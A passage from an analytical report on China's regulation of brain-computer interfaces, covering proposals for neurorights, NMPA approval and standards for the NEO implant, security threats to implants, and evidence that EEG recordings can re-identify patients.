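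Zhao Yu's scheme usefully reserves the strictest rule for the most private material, but its layers are not fixed. A raw recording from a speech area may contain words that nobody can decode today, and a better decoder could turn the same file into cognitive content. Absolute protection is also awkward for a speech implant, because the patient wants the device to turn some of their thoughts into words. The rule would have to depend on what the patient meant to communicate, which decoders cannot yet judge reliably.

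In *The legal theoretical foundation and regulatory framework for neurodata protection*, Wang Yuxin (2026) argues that the present law is inadequate because neural data can reveal emotions, preferences and intentions that a person has never expressed, and one consent cannot cover all the later uses. She would amend Article 28 to classify neural data as "highly sensitive" and extend the Civil Code's definition of privacy to brain activity and the content of thoughts. In the meantime, the government could issue interim measures, as it did for generative AI. She also proposes an international declaration and eventually a UN convention.

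Her strongest point is that patients who consent to a recording can't foresee what a future decoder will find in it. Her argument that the current definition of sensitive information cannot cover neural data is less convincing, because the definition's harm test is open-ended and already protects dignity. Naming neural data in the definition would still spare companies and courts from arguing over whether it is covered. Xie Yuanyang (2026), of China University of Political Science and Law, takes a similar position and wants a ban on commercialising neural data. A complete ban could stop companies from training medical decoders on neural data, even with patients' consent.

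Yu Hao (2026), in *On Neurorights as an Emerging Category of Rights*, goes furthest, arguing for "neurorights" as basic rights that would protect mental privacy, mental integrity, cognitive liberty (a person's freedom to control their own mind) and continuity of identity. Yu Hao would recognise mental privacy and integrity as constitutional values, list neural data as sensitive information and forbid compulsory interference with the brain.

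*Neural Rights Issues in Brain Computer Interfaces* (Yu Naizhong and Feng Zihan, 2026) describes the main objections to neural rights. Some critics say that neurotechnology raises no fundamentally new privacy problem and that regulators should deal with its risks through supervision and technical standards. Others think that campaigners exaggerate what the devices can do, or that terms like "cognitive liberty" are too vague for courts to apply. The evidence on decoding so far supports the complaint about exaggeration.

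The case for new rights is stronger where data law works badly. The PIPL governs information, so it offers little protection against a device that stimulates the brain to change someone's mood. It also makes an exception when a state body has a statutory duty to collect data. A constitutional right could in theory limit such statutes, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a law as unconstitutional, so the legislature would have to enforce the limit on itself.

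In late 2026, public discussion favoured moving slowly. Legal Daily (2026) interviewed two law professors in October about whether BCIs need their own statute. Zhao Jingwu of Beihang University said existing laws and ethics rules were enough at this stage. Liu Shuang of Tianjin University preferred to start with departmental rules and standards that treat surgical and non-surgical devices differently, and to write a special law after gaining more experience. In November, the industry ministry set up a working group on BCI standards, with teams for data and safety governance (Zhang, 2026, *China sets up BCI standardization working group amid commercialization push*).

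Qiushi took a more urgent tone, warning that unresolved legal questions would hold the industry back. It called for separate consent for neural data and a ban on manipulating people's minds, both without exceptions. Neither Qiushi nor the scholars in Legal Daily proposed a particular bill. For now, a specific rule is most likely to come from a regulation or standard, which officials could issue faster than the legislature could pass a law. Companies could more easily ignore a standard, though, unless regulators made it compulsory.

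## Checking what the device regulator and ethics committees examined

Before NEO went on sale, its maker had to convince the NMPA that the implant was safe and effective, and hospital ethics committees had to approve the trials that supplied the evidence. Both kinds of review consider patients' data to some extent, but neither is designed to determine what a company may do with the recordings years later.

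### How an implant reaches the market

China sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and implanted BCIs belong to Class III, the highest. According to Conventus Law, the company needs the NMPA's approval, based on clinical trials at top-tier hospitals. An ethics committee must review each trial, participants must consent in writing, and the company may not charge them for anything connected with the trial.

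NEO went through a special review for innovative devices, in which NMPA staff get involved before the company applies, advise it individually and examine documents as they arrive. *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway* (Qi, 2026) reports that NeuroXess's implant for hand movement entered the same programme in July 2026. Li Xiaojian, a professor who founded another BCI company, told Qi that this route "bypasses routine evaluation procedures". In its Announcement No. 63 of 2025, the NMPA promises closer contact between applicants and reviewers and more technical guidance, neither of which means accepting weaker evidence.

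Implantable BCIs can also qualify for priority review because, ChinaTechNews reports, they are listed in the NMPA's *Catalogue of High-End Medical Devices for Priority Approval* (2025). Listed products enter priority review once the review centre has checked the application and published its decision without objection.

Under guidance issued by the NMPA's review centre in 2022, a company whose device depends on software should submit more than clinical results. It should also provide a report on how it built and tested the software, and another on cybersecurity, including which data the device exchanges and over which connections. If the device uses AI, the company must also explain the algorithm and where its training data came from. A separate standard covers the cybersecurity of medical electrical equipment, and Shanghai's drug regulator taught it on the same morning in April 2026 as the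 new BCI terminology. Reviewers therefore examine data mainly to find out whether someone could tamper with the device or whether poor data could make it malfunction.

Little is public about what the regulator and ethics committees examined for NEO. The NMPA's notice lists the device's parts and describes which patients may have it. Fudan University has reported that the main trial had 32 patients, and Liu and colleagues published detailed results for the first patient. Neuracle's software and cybersecurity reports do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check which connections the NMPA examined, or what NEO's "clinical management software" sends and to whom.

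The trial's size also limits what the approval can establish. If none of 32 patients had a particular complication, the true rate could still be as high as 9 percent. A trial this small is even less likely to reveal a rare failure in how a company handles data, which might be discovered only years later.

### Four sets of BCI rules

China's rules specific to BCIs began with research ethics. The national science ethics committee's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* are dated December 2023, and the science ministry issued them in February 2024. They give more direct instructions on neural data than any of the other BCI documents. An ethics committee must approve what data the researchers collect and who may look at it. The researchers need a plan for managing and disposing of the data, which must be protected at every stage from collection to publication.

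The guidelines list a person's state of mind, health, personality and even finances among the things neural data might reveal. They require written consent, and fresh consent if new risks emerge or anything else arises that might change a participant's mind. Participants may leave at any stage without conditions, and researchers must be open with them about how they collect, store, process, transfer and publish brain signals. These are good protections, but they apply to research, and the guidelines set no penalties of their own.

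In the summer of 2025, seven government departments, led by the industry ministry and the state planning commission, published a plan for the BCI industry. They aim for breakthroughs in key technologies and an initial system of standards by 2027, and for two or three globally influential companies by 2030. They also promise to consider development and security together, according to a translation by Georgetown University's CSET research centre. But the plan is industrial policy, and its headline targets concern products, companies and standards. The national five-year plan for 2026–30 bears more directly on data because it calls for Chinese-language neural datasets, which gives hospitals and companies an official reason to collect more recordings.

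China's first standard for BCI medical devices took effect on 1 January 2026, according to TechNode's *China issues first industry standard for brain-computer interface medical devices* (2025). The standard covers terminology. According to Dawn's *Brain-computer interface technology sees broader application, benefiting patients* (2026), it defines which products count as BCI medical devices, classifies the technical approaches and standardizes the names of signals. A company can comply with it without changing how it handles recordings. A second standard, from 2025, covers tests for implants that sense brain activity and respond by stimulating the brain, which NEO does not do.

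On 30 June 2026 the NMPA released two sets of principles, one for classifying BCI devices and one for naming them. According to *NMPA rolls out guiding principles for brain-computer interface devices* (Wang, 2026), a BCI medical device is one that measures signals from the central nervous system, decodes them in real time and lets the patient interact with an external device, to improve, restore or replace a function of the nervous system.

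Cisema's *China Releases First Regulatory Guidance for Brain-Computer Interface Medical Devices* explains that all implanted BCIs are Class III. Devices worn outside the head are mostly Class III too, but a device that helps stroke patients retrain their limbs can be Class II if it doesn't use AI. Adding AI raises it to Class III because an algorithm that misreads the patient's intention could cause an injury. The NMPA thus treats AI as a physical risk, and the classification does not depend on how much a device reveals about its user.

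Under the naming principles, a product's name must describe how the product touches the body, what technology it uses and what it does. One of their examples is NEO's name, "Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Hand Motor Function Compensation System". A patient can't tell from such a name whether the device contains a language model or sends data to a company.

Products for entertainment, daily assistance or enhancing healthy people fall outside the device rules. Their makers must label them as not for medical purposes and may not claim medical benefits. *Brain-computer interface gains traction in nation* (Li, 2025) cites a Chinese fund manager's estimate that about 43 percent of BCIs worldwide have non-medical uses. The exclusion leaves healthy users without help from the device regulator, and their brain signals are also the hardest to classify as sensitive under the PIPL.

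### The standard for AI training data

The most important of the rules for neural data is the standard, mentioned earlier, on the recordings that companies use to train AI. It takes effect on 1 September 2027. The NMPA's Announcement No. 79 of 2026, dated 24 August and published on 14 September, lists it as YY/T 2029—2026. Its title translates roughly as "quality requirements and evaluation methods for EEG datasets used in AI algorithms". A laboratory at Tianjin University helped draft it. The NMPA used an expedited procedure, but still approved the standard about 19 months after the drafting was announced.

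The standard addresses inconsistencies in how institutions record brain signals. In *How will a new BCI standard affect your life and mine?* (2026), by the state broadcaster CCTV, Li Shu, one of the drafters, said institutions had been using different numbers of channels, sampling rates and labelling methods. He compared the results to files written in different dialects. His examples were 64 and 128 channels, and sampling rates of 2 and 1,000 Hz. The 2 Hz figure is probably a slip, because sampling twice a second can't capture activity faster than 1 Hz, and a decoder like NEO's needs much faster signals.

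According to TechNode's *China issues first AI-plus-brain-computer interface medical-device standard* (2026), the standard covers how data is collected, processed, labelled, stored and accessed. Luo Minmin, head of the Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, told CCTV that its collection rules specify where electrodes go, how often the device samples and how researchers record the data.

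Annotation means labelling each stretch of a recording with what the patient was doing, so that the software can learn to connect the two. Suppose a patient imagines grasping for five seconds at a time, but the labels start one second late. A fifth of the grasping data would be labelled "rest", and the decoder would learn to ignore the beginning of each grasp. Beijing's draft inspection guide for AI medical devices shows how a regulator might check for such errors. It would require different people to label the data, review the labels and settle disagreements, with records of each person's training.

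Storage and access are the parts of the standard closest to privacy, but the NMPA has only named them as topics. It has not said who may open a dataset or how long a company may keep it. The standard's purpose is consistent quality, so these parts probably deal mostly with keeping files intact and readable by authorised users. Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said the standard would reduce safety risks "at the data level" (Du and Li, 2026, *China releases world's first AI-enabled brain-computer interface medical device standard*). He described the risk that poor data would lead a device to misread a patient's intention, and did not mention leaks or misuse.

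The standard very probably covers implants as well as electrodes on the scalp, although the word "EEG" in English reports suggests only the latter. The official scope, quoted in Xinhua's Chinese-language report, is datasets for BCI medical devices whose AI processes *naodian* signals, with no distinction between implanted and worn devices. *Naodian*, literally "brain electricity", is the usual Chinese word for EEG but has a wider meaning. The 2024 ethics guidelines define it as activity recorded at the surface of the brain or the scalp. The NMPA's list of NEO's parts, translated in *The first invasive brain-machine interface medical device approved for market*, also uses it for the implanted electrodes and the decoding software.

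On this reading, the standard applies to NEO, Beinao-1 and NeuroXess's implants, which all record from the surface of the brain or from outside the dura. It is less certain that it applies to StairMed's implant, which records single neurons inside the brain tissue. A broad reading of "brain electricity" would include those signals, but the ethics guidelines' definition would not.

The standard applies to datasets based on how companies use them, so it could also cover recordings that did not come from a BCI. For example, if a company trained a BCI on iBrain's recordings from epilepsy patients, the dataset would have to meet the same quality requirements.

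The standard's force is open to dispute. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. Luo nevertheless called it a threshold for registration and said that products with substandard data would not reach the market. Both can be true, because reviewers can judge products against a recommended standard and ask a company that ignores it to prove its data is just as good. However, Luo has an interest in the outcome, because his institute developed Beinao-1, and he said that hard requirements would help companies with real technical strength stand out.

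Luo's other predictions matter more for privacy. He expects institutions to share datasets for training algorithms, and hospitals to combine their recordings. A patient who moves to another hospital could take the data that trained their decoder and avoid calibrating the device again. But incompatible formats have also accidentally limited reuse of the data. Once any company can read any hospital's files, patients will depend more on the consent rules.

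The NMPA approved NEO almost 18 months before the standard takes effect. The registration lasts five years, and Neuracle must apply to renew it by September 2030, six months before it expires. Unless the company applies for a significant change before then, the renewal may be the first time reviewers compare the decoder's training data with the standard.

### What approval leaves open

The NMPA approves a specific version of a device for a specific use. Companies can change a good deal afterwards, and the device rules cover some of those changes much better than others. Some entries in this table are inferences from the general rules, because the NMPA has published nothing on language models connected to implants.

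| Change after approval | What device rules check | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Updated decoder | Whether it is still safe and accurate, with approval needed for major updates | Whether patients agreed to the use of their recordings |
| New language model inside the decoder | The same | Whether the model's provider keeps the text |
| New version of a chatbot the patient talks to | Probably nothing, if the chatbot is not part of the registered device | Its accuracy, and what happens to the conversations |
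| Recordings reused for another product | The quality of the data, from September 2027 | Whether the patient agreed |
| New privacy terms | Nothing | Whether patients can refuse them |
| Sale of the company | Who takes over the registration | Who receives the recordings and on what terms |

The PIPL covers consent and what happens to data when a company is sold. Patients therefore have to look to two authorities, and the device regulator's approval is not evidence that a company complies with data protection law.

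Decoder updates illustrate the difference. Under the 2022 guidance, major software updates need the NMPA's approval, while the company handles minor ones through its own quality system. Retraining a decoder on more recordings can count as minor if the decoder's performance doesn't change significantly. That makes sense for safety, but the company may have added hundreds of patients' recordings to the training data, and the NMPA would have had no reason to review the update before its release.

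What the regulator examines in a speech implant would depend largely on which software counts as part of the device. The June 2026 principles generally classify BCI software as part of the whole system. A language model that chooses between "buy" and "sell" affects what the patient appears to say, so it should fall within the registered device. A general chatbot that receives the finished sentence would probably fall outside it, like a website visited with an approved mouse. The chatbot's provider could replace the model without telling the implant's maker. The NMPA could prevent this by requiring companies to list connected services in their applications and report changes to those services.

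According to Conventus Law, after approval the company must run follow-up studies, manage risks, report adverse events, track each device and be able to recall it. These duties might catch some failures of decoded output. If a speech implant displayed the wrong answer to a doctor's question and the patient received the wrong treatment, for example, the company would have to treat it as a safety problem. A leak of someone's private sentences would be harder to fit into a system built around injury and malfunction, and recalling the device would not retrieve recordings that others had already copied.

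Some of these duties increase the amount of data. Follow-up studies need information about how patients are doing, and tracking each device requires a record that links it to a person. Revised manufacturing rules, which became fully effective in November 2026, require companies to control access to electronic records, back them up and log who changed what. *Medical Device Regulatory Updates in China*, a presentation by an NMPA official (Li, 2026), describes these as rules for production data. They would help an inspector trace a faulty batch of implants, but they were not written to let patients see who has opened their brain recordings.

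### When a trial patient becomes an ordinary patient

While an implant is in a trial, an ethics committee has authority over the study's data. It can reject a plan to give a company access to raw signals or ask the researchers to rewrite the consent form. But committees may not use this power well, as the neurosurgeon quoted earlier observed that they concentrate on safety.

Once the device is approved, a hospital that implants it is providing treatment, so the ethics committee no longer has a study protocol to approve, even if the hospital had it examine the new treatment before offering it. The ordinary rules for medical records, the company's terms and the PIPL then govern the recordings. Two patients at Huashan Hospital could therefore have the same implant but different protection. A committee would have decided who could see a trial participant's recordings, while a patient who had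 surgery in July 2026 might be relying on a contract.

The change is awkward for trial patients too, because they may keep their implants after the study ends. Under the ethics guidelines, doctors should decide at that point whether to remove the device. The guidelines also require a plan for disposing of the data, but the researchers and the committee decide what it contains. A good plan would specify when the trial's rules stop applying and require the company to ask for the patient's consent again before treating new recordings as commercial data.

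A hospital needs ethics review again if it wants to use treatment records for research. China's 2023 measures on medical research let some studies of anonymised data skip the review, but only if they involve no sensitive personal information or commercial interests, so most work with a BCI company should still need it. This safeguard is weak when a company trains a new decoder on its customers' recordings and regards this as product improvement, because it might never ask a committee for review.

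Ethics committees have become more important for early research. Regulations in force since 1 May 2026 let institutions begin clinical research on new biomedical technologies without prior government permission, provided they complete their own scientific and ethics reviews first and register the work with the National Health Commission within five working days. Conventus Law notes that a finished implant still needs Class III registration, and that it is unclear how far early BCI research can use the new route. If it can, a hospital's own committee may be the only body that examines the data plans for a new speech implant before the first patient has surgery.

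In China Daily's *Risks and benefits of BCI call for clear eye* (2026), Liu Fang, head of the Beijing Medical Ethics Association, calls for ethical oversight throughout the technology's life, including continuing supervision of trials and real-world use and standard procedures for maintaining, upgrading and recycling devices. She also warns that BCIs may capture brain activity beyond what the user intended, and treats consent and control over neural data as central to ethical governance. Her proposal would close the gap between trial and treatment if it gave a committee the power to review later uses of recordings from patients treated commercially, but she does not say who would do this or how.

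### What billing adds

Paying for an implant creates records unrelated to decoding. In 2025, Shanghai introduced three charges for BCI services: implanting an invasive device, removing one, and fitting a non-invasive one. The Shanghai medical insurance bureau and health commission's notice on BCI prices (2025) requires hospitals to tell both bodies when they start offering these services. Hospitals must also upload billing data to the national medical insurance platform.

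None of this requires brain signals, but a charge for implantation under a patient's name reveals that they have a brain implant and, if the implant is NEO, that they almost certainly have a spinal cord injury. A charge for removal reveals that the patient no longer has the implant, perhaps because it failed. These records are also likely to outlast the patient's relationship with the manufacturer. Even if Neuracle deleted every recording at a patient's request, the patient would still appear in the hospital's accounts and on the national platform.

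The national insurance authority gave NEO a product code within 48 hours of the device's approval. Hospitals and insurers use the code to identify the product, but it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for it, and Shanghai's notice excluded BCI services from the city's basic medical insurance for the time being. Conventus Law therefore goes too far in describing the code as completing the path to reimbursement.

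Private insurers, which already cover NEO to some extent, may also receive patients' data. The bill and a doctor's report should normally be enough for a claim. An insurer could also ask for a log of the glove's use to check whether it was still helping, but raw signals would be excessive for either purpose. Neither Neuracle nor any insurer appears to have published what a claim for NEO requires. A patient should find out what the insurer requires before signing, because refusing to share the log later could put the payment at risk.

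### Whether oversight is keeping pace

The official timetable supports the worry that sales are running ahead of oversight. The NMPA approved NEO before it had settled how to classify BCIs. Under a leading neurosurgeon's roadmap, hospitals across the country would start piloting Beinao-1 in 2027, the year its developers plan to apply for registration. Yet China does not expect a full set of clinical guidelines and technical standards until 2030, according to China Daily's *Homegrown BCI system set to expand* (2026). NeuroXess said its new factory would be able to deliver tens of thousands of sets a year, far more than the number of people in the country who have an implant today.

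Li Xiaojian told Qi that American projects move more slowly but put verified clinical results first, while China has the advantage of many patients and hospitals. Paradromics, an American competitor, plays down the approval in *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S.*, arguing that headlines about China pulling ahead missed the nuances. This dispute is about the technology's importance and doesn't show that Chinese regulators were careless.

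Officials see the same events as a sign of foresight. The terminology standard was in force ten weeks before NEO's approval, and the NMPA calls its dataset standard the first of its kind in the world. *China sets global standards in this field* (2026), a People's Daily Online commentary, argues that standards should come moderately ahead of a technology and act as its "safety valve". It adds that eight other countries contributed to a Chinese-led international BCI standard published in April 2026. Conventus Law is also positive about the regulatory environment, but it writes for companies and investors, who benefit from predictable rules whether or not those rules protect patients' data.

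The officials have the better case on technical standards, since few regulators have defined BCI terms, classes and dataset quality while the market was still this small. But the device standards issued so far set requirements for the quality of recordings and don't cover what a company may later do with them, so the critics have the better case on data. The industry ministry's draft plan calls for at least 40 new or revised BCI standards by 2028, and its new working group on standards could take up the reuse of patients' recordings.

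## Testing security and anonymity

Neuracle's cybersecurity filings for NEO do not appear to be public, so outsiders have to judge the implant's security from research on similar devices. That research covers attacks on confidentiality, which expose information such as a patient's stolen recordings, and attacks on integrity, which change information so that a glove opens at the wrong moment or a screen shows words the patient never said.

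### Points of exposure

Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces*, imagine a typical patient with a wireless implant and list the ways an attacker might reach it. They think physical tampering is unlikely, because the implant is inside the patient's head, and worry more about attacks over networks. They expect most patients to face unskilled opportunists and prominent people to face targeted attacks. These are informed guesses about a hypothetical patient. Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, cover more points of attack, from chip factories to cloud servers.

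| Point | Possible harm | Ordinary defence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wireless link | Someone nearby intercepts signals or sends false ones | Encryption, and pairing that checks both devices' identity | Laboratory attacks on headsets, known Bluetooth flaws in other products |
| Receiver | A thief reads stored recordings, or a supplier delivers a tampered unit | Little or no storage, and a digital credential proving the unit is genuine | Tampering with other electronics, conjecture for BCIs |
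| Phone or computer | Malware copies decoded text or changes commands | Few other programs, and separate logins for viewing data and changing settings | Conjecture for implants |
| Hospital system | Criminals steal recordings or lock staff out of them | Limited access, and backups kept elsewhere | Frequent attacks on healthcare, no known case involving implant recordings |
| Cloud service | An intruder copies recordings or conversations, or alters results | Sending less data, encryption, early deletion | Breach at a health app company, not known to involve brain recordings |
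| Software update | A faulty or malicious update changes the decoder or disables the implant | Signed updates, checks before installation, a way to restore the old version | Malware placed on a pacemaker by researchers, conjecture for BCIs |

Software updates can protect an implant, but they can also put it at risk. Schroder and colleagues expect an implant to run for 12 to 15 years, during which someone will almost certainly find flaws in its software. If the manufacturer couldn't send updates wirelessly, those flaws would remain unless the patient had another operation. NEO's decoding runs on a computer outside the body, where a bad update is easier to reverse.

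NEO also records from the brain without stimulating it, so an attacker who took over the system could not use it to send current into the patient's brain. The most likely source of physical harm is the glove, which might drop a cup of hot tea or fail to release an object. Removing the coil would cut the implant's power.

A false sentence from a speech implant could do more damage. Schroder and colleagues list added or missing words among the harms specific to BCIs. The language model already makes uncertain decoding look fluent, so a doctor or relative would have trouble spotting a sentence that an attacker had changed. The patient might notice but be unable to say so, because they speak through the compromised device. A separate signal for yes and no, such as an eye movement, would let them reject the sentence.

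Attackers can also harm patients by making a system unavailable. Ransomware encrypts an organisation's files until the organisation pays, and Bagley and colleagues cite more than 4,700 confirmed ransomware attacks across all industries in the first nine months of 2025. If an attack locked the only copy of a patient's decoder, the patient could not use the implant until someone restored or retrained the decoder. Retraining might take only ten minutes of calibration for NEO, but a speech patient could lose hours of work.

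### What attackers have managed so far

The clearest demonstrations of attacks involve headsets. *When Thoughts Go Digital*, by two lawyers at the firm Cooley (Mathews and Kim, 2026), describes laboratory experiments in which researchers used radio signals to inject false brain waves into headsets. These attacks on integrity crashed a drone, interfered with a meditation program and made a text system write "I HATE MIT" when the user meant "I LOVE MIT". In an attack on confidentiality, researchers showed people chosen images and used their involuntary brain responses to extract information such as bank PINs and home addresses.

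Neither result applies directly to NEO. An implant's electrodes and wiring differ from a headset's, and no study reviewed here tested the radio attack on an implant. The image experiment required people to look at particular pictures while the attacker recorded their responses, so an attacker could not repeat it with only stolen recordings of ordinary grasping.

Researchers have attacked other medical devices, including an insulin pump in 2011. Those attacks show that a device can pass a strict safety review and still have serious security flaws. No study reviewed here demonstrates an attack on a BCI implanted in a person, and the published work on implants is mainly threat models and reviews.

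Recorded Future is more alarmed in *Emerging Threats to Neurotechnology*. The company, which sells security services, predicts that criminals and states will increasingly steal brain data for extortion, surveillance and espionage. It cites one flaw in a consumer brain-wave monitor that would let attackers disrupt the readings remotely, and a breach reported in June 2026 by Glucobit, whose Reframe app helps people drink less. The app collects information about users' drinking, daily habits and emotional well-being, which could help a blackmailer, but the breach is not evidence that anyone stole brain recordings.

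Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the threat, and its advice includes buying one of its products. Its analysis also gives the wrong month for NEO's approval (June instead of March) and focuses on Chinese espionage against American companies, which has little bearing on a patient in Shanghai. Its most useful example for patients is a cyberattack on the medical company Stryker, which delayed some operations because Stryker could not deliver patient-specific products. An attack on an implant's manufacturer could similarly affect patients without compromising any implant.

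None of these security analyses reports a breach of recordings from a brain implant. That is only mildly reassuring, because China has only about 120 long-term implant patients and so there has been little data to steal. The public also might not hear of a breach, since Article 57 of the PIPL requires a handler to notify the authorities and usually the people affected, but not to announce it publicly.

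### Why removing names may not anonymise a recording

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, agree with Chen that removing names and ID numbers is not enough. They argue that the signal contains identifying information from the start because it reflects the person's anatomy, habits of response and long-term health. They work at the PLA Information Engineering University, a Chinese military university.

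Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, distinguish singling someone out from re-identifying them. If software finds that file P07 from one hospital and file X31 from another came from the same brain, it has singled out a person without naming them. If X31 also includes the person's name, the match re-identifies the person in P07.

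Newer studies have matched people using recordings that, unlike those in the "brainprint" experiment Chen cited, were made for other purposes. These studies are closer to what could happen with a leaked archive.

In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) used two public datasets of EEG recordings from people imagining movements, one with 9 people and the other with 54. They trained software on one session from each person, then tested whether it could identify who had produced each short recording in another session. Its best accuracy was 90.8 percent in both datasets. When they combined 50 recordings from the same person, another method identified the person every time in the smaller dataset and 90.7 percent of the time in the larger one. The software used covariance matrices, the same type of feature that NEO's decoder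 uses. A company that deleted NEO's raw signals but kept the features could therefore still hold identifiable data.

The pattern can last for months. Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, trained software on EEG from 15 people and tested it on recordings made 199 days later. It identified the right person 75 percent of the time. Differences between people accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in the features they measured, while changes between sessions accounted for about 2 percent. The researchers did not remove muscle activity and other interference, so part of each person's signature may not come from the brain. This makes little difference to privacy, because a lasting pattern can link two files to the same person whatever its source.

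In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) tested whether software could tell if two recordings came from the same person, using 6,007 sessions from 345 people. The equal error rate, the point at which the software wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person, was 6.7 percent after a day and 14.3 percent after a year.

An AI model's internal features can also reveal whose brain signals it is processing. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) reports that a simple classifier identified people across sessions with 48 percent accuracy, using internal features that a model computed from EEG while doing another task. The experiment doesn't show that someone could extract a training patient's identity from the finished model alone.

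The closest evidence on implants comes from rats. In *Optimal Feature Analysis for Identification Based on Intracranial Brain Signals*, Li, Qi and Pan (2023) put electrodes into the motor cortex of ten rats and recorded them running on a treadmill. Software trained and tested on the same day identified individual rats with 98 percent accuracy. When trained on only the first day, it averaged 67 percent over the following 13 recording days. Training on 13 days raised accuracy on the last day to 93 percent.

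| Study | Group | Time between recordings | Result | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan | 9 people, EEG | Separate sessions, gap not stated | 90.8% correct | 11.1% |
| Muhaimin and Nagarajan | 54 people, EEG | Separate sessions, gap not stated | 90.8% correct | 1.85% |
| Ugail and colleagues | 15 people, EEG | 199 days | 75% correct | 6.7% |
| Ugail and colleagues | 395 people, EEG | Same sessions | 40.5% correct | 0.25% |
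| Fallahi and colleagues | 345 people, EEG | 1 day, then 1 year | 6.7%, then 14.3% equal error rate | 50% |
| *When Certificates Fail* | 15 people, features from EEG | Separate sessions, gap not stated | 48% correct | 6.7% |
| Li and colleagues | 10 rats, implanted electrodes | Later days, up to the 14th recording day | 67% correct | 10% |

The rats' electrodes were handmade, so the software may have learned to recognise differences between the implants as well as between the brains. The same could happen with patients, since every implant sits in a slightly different place. However, the rats became harder to recognise as their electrodes shifted. No study reviewed here has tested whether software can recognise people from implanted electrodes. The EEG studies mostly used electrodes across the head, while NEO has eight contacts over one small area. NEO recordings probably contain some identifying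 pattern, but we don't know how strong it is or how long it lasts.

### From 20 people to 100,000

High accuracy in a small group can be misleading. Suppose software picks the right person 95 percent of the time among 20 people, which means the right person has to score higher than 19 strangers. If each stranger has the same independent chance, q, of looking like a better match, then:

**(1 − q)¹⁹ = 0.95**

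This makes q about 0.27 percent. In a database of 100,000 people, about 270 strangers would look like better matches than the right person, so the software would almost never rank that person first.

The errors might be less evenly spread, though. If 5 percent of recordings are too noisy to identify and the other 95 percent are unmistakable, accuracy would stay at 95 percent in a database of any size. A test on 20 people can't distinguish between these possibilities, so it provides very little evidence about accuracy among 100,000.

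Accuracy does seem to fall as groups get larger. Pernet and colleagues cite a study of matching MRI head scans to photographs after software had removed the faces. The estimated accuracy was 9.6 percent with 157 possible people, 0.8 percent with 6,500 and 0.03 percent with 865,000. For EEG, the test on 395 people identified the right person only 40.5 percent of the time, even though it used recordings from the same sessions. But the right person was among the top five guesses 91.3 percent of the time, and a shortlist can be useful to someone who knows something else about the person.

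At the one-day error rate found by Fallahi and colleagues, a search of a database of 100,000 people would wrongly match about 6,700 strangers, far too many for an attacker to identify the right person from the match alone. If the attacker also knows that the person is a man in his fifties with a spinal cord injury and a brain implant, only one candidate may be left.

Pernet and colleagues rated raw EEG at 2 out of 5 for re-identification and 3 for singling out. They consider re-identification unlikely mainly because no large public databases link brain recordings to names. This is a good argument about outsiders, but hospitals and manufacturers hold named recordings, and an employee or intruder could compare those with a supposedly anonymous file. The ratings also exclude implants and apply to data already stripped of identifying details. Pernet and colleagues are mostly brain-imaging researchers,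 who benefit from easier data sharing, but their reasoning is open and easy to check.

### Why implant patients are easy to identify

NEO has only 14 commercial implant patients, so someone could identify one of them without analysing brain signals. The approval covers ages 18 to 60, which gives 43 possible ages. If patients' ages were spread evenly across that range, the chance that none of the other 13 shared a given patient's age would be (42/43)¹³, or about 74 percent. If patients were also spread evenly across five hospitals, age and hospital together would single out about 94 percent of them. Adding the year of injury, with ten equally likely years, would raise this to more than 99 percent.

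Real patients are not spread so evenly, and a unique record in a table doesn't by itself identify the patient. But news reports can link that record to a name. Family, neighbours and former colleagues would recognise the trial participant who lost all four limbs and learned to play chess through his implant, and so might anyone who had read about him.

The devices can also draw attention. *Ethical Guidance for Investigational Implantable Neural Device Studies* notes that journalists intruded on users of earlier neurotechnology, who were easy to spot because their devices were visible. NEO's implant is hidden, but its scalp coil and robotic glove are visible.

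Everyone in a collection of NEO recordings has the same type of injury, so the dataset can reveal a diagnosis even without individual details such as age and hospital. Publishing broad age bands, leaving out the hospital and delaying the release until there are more patients would reduce the other risks. Researchers should also remove faces from any head scans before sharing them with the recordings, because raw MRI and CT scans were the only type of data that Pernet and colleagues classed as directly identifiable.

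For now, controlling who can open the recordings will protect these patients better than calling the recordings anonymous. The NEO trial already restricts access to its dataset on Zenodo.

### What the technical remedies cost

The simplest way to protect recordings from a cloud service is to decode them locally instead of sending them there. NEO's decoder could run on a laptop, so decoding locally should not reduce accuracy, and it should reduce delay because the data would not have to travel to a server. The manufacturer would lose data that it could use to find faults, so patients might need a way to send a short recording when something goes wrong. Malware on the local computer could still read all the recordings.

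Sending features instead of raw signals is a weaker version of the same idea. In *NeuroPriv*, Gomasta and Chhaglani (2026) found that compact EEG features intended to show a person's cognitive state also revealed their identity, age and gender. They then trained software to produce features that kept the useful information and suppressed the rest. Accuracy at identifying people fell from 69.2 to 20.6 percent, while accuracy on the intended task fell only from 78.8 to 78.1 percent. In *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025) similarly generated altered EEG that was much harder to link to a person but still usable for classifying sleep stages.

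Both methods depend on knowing in advance what the data is for. They are suitable for controlling a glove, but much less so for a shared resource like iBrain, because researchers may later want information that the software has removed.

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. It can protect the wireless link and stored files, and cryptographic checks can reveal whether someone has altered the data. The main constraint inside an implant is power, because a device that uses too much may heat the surrounding tissue. Schroder and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which seven earlier designs, including ones from Medtronic and Neuralink, had no encryption. The survey team designed a chip that included encryption and stayed below 15 milliwatts, which shows that power is a weak reason to leave it out. The survey is old and covered no Chinese implant, so it can't show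 whether NEO encrypts its signals.

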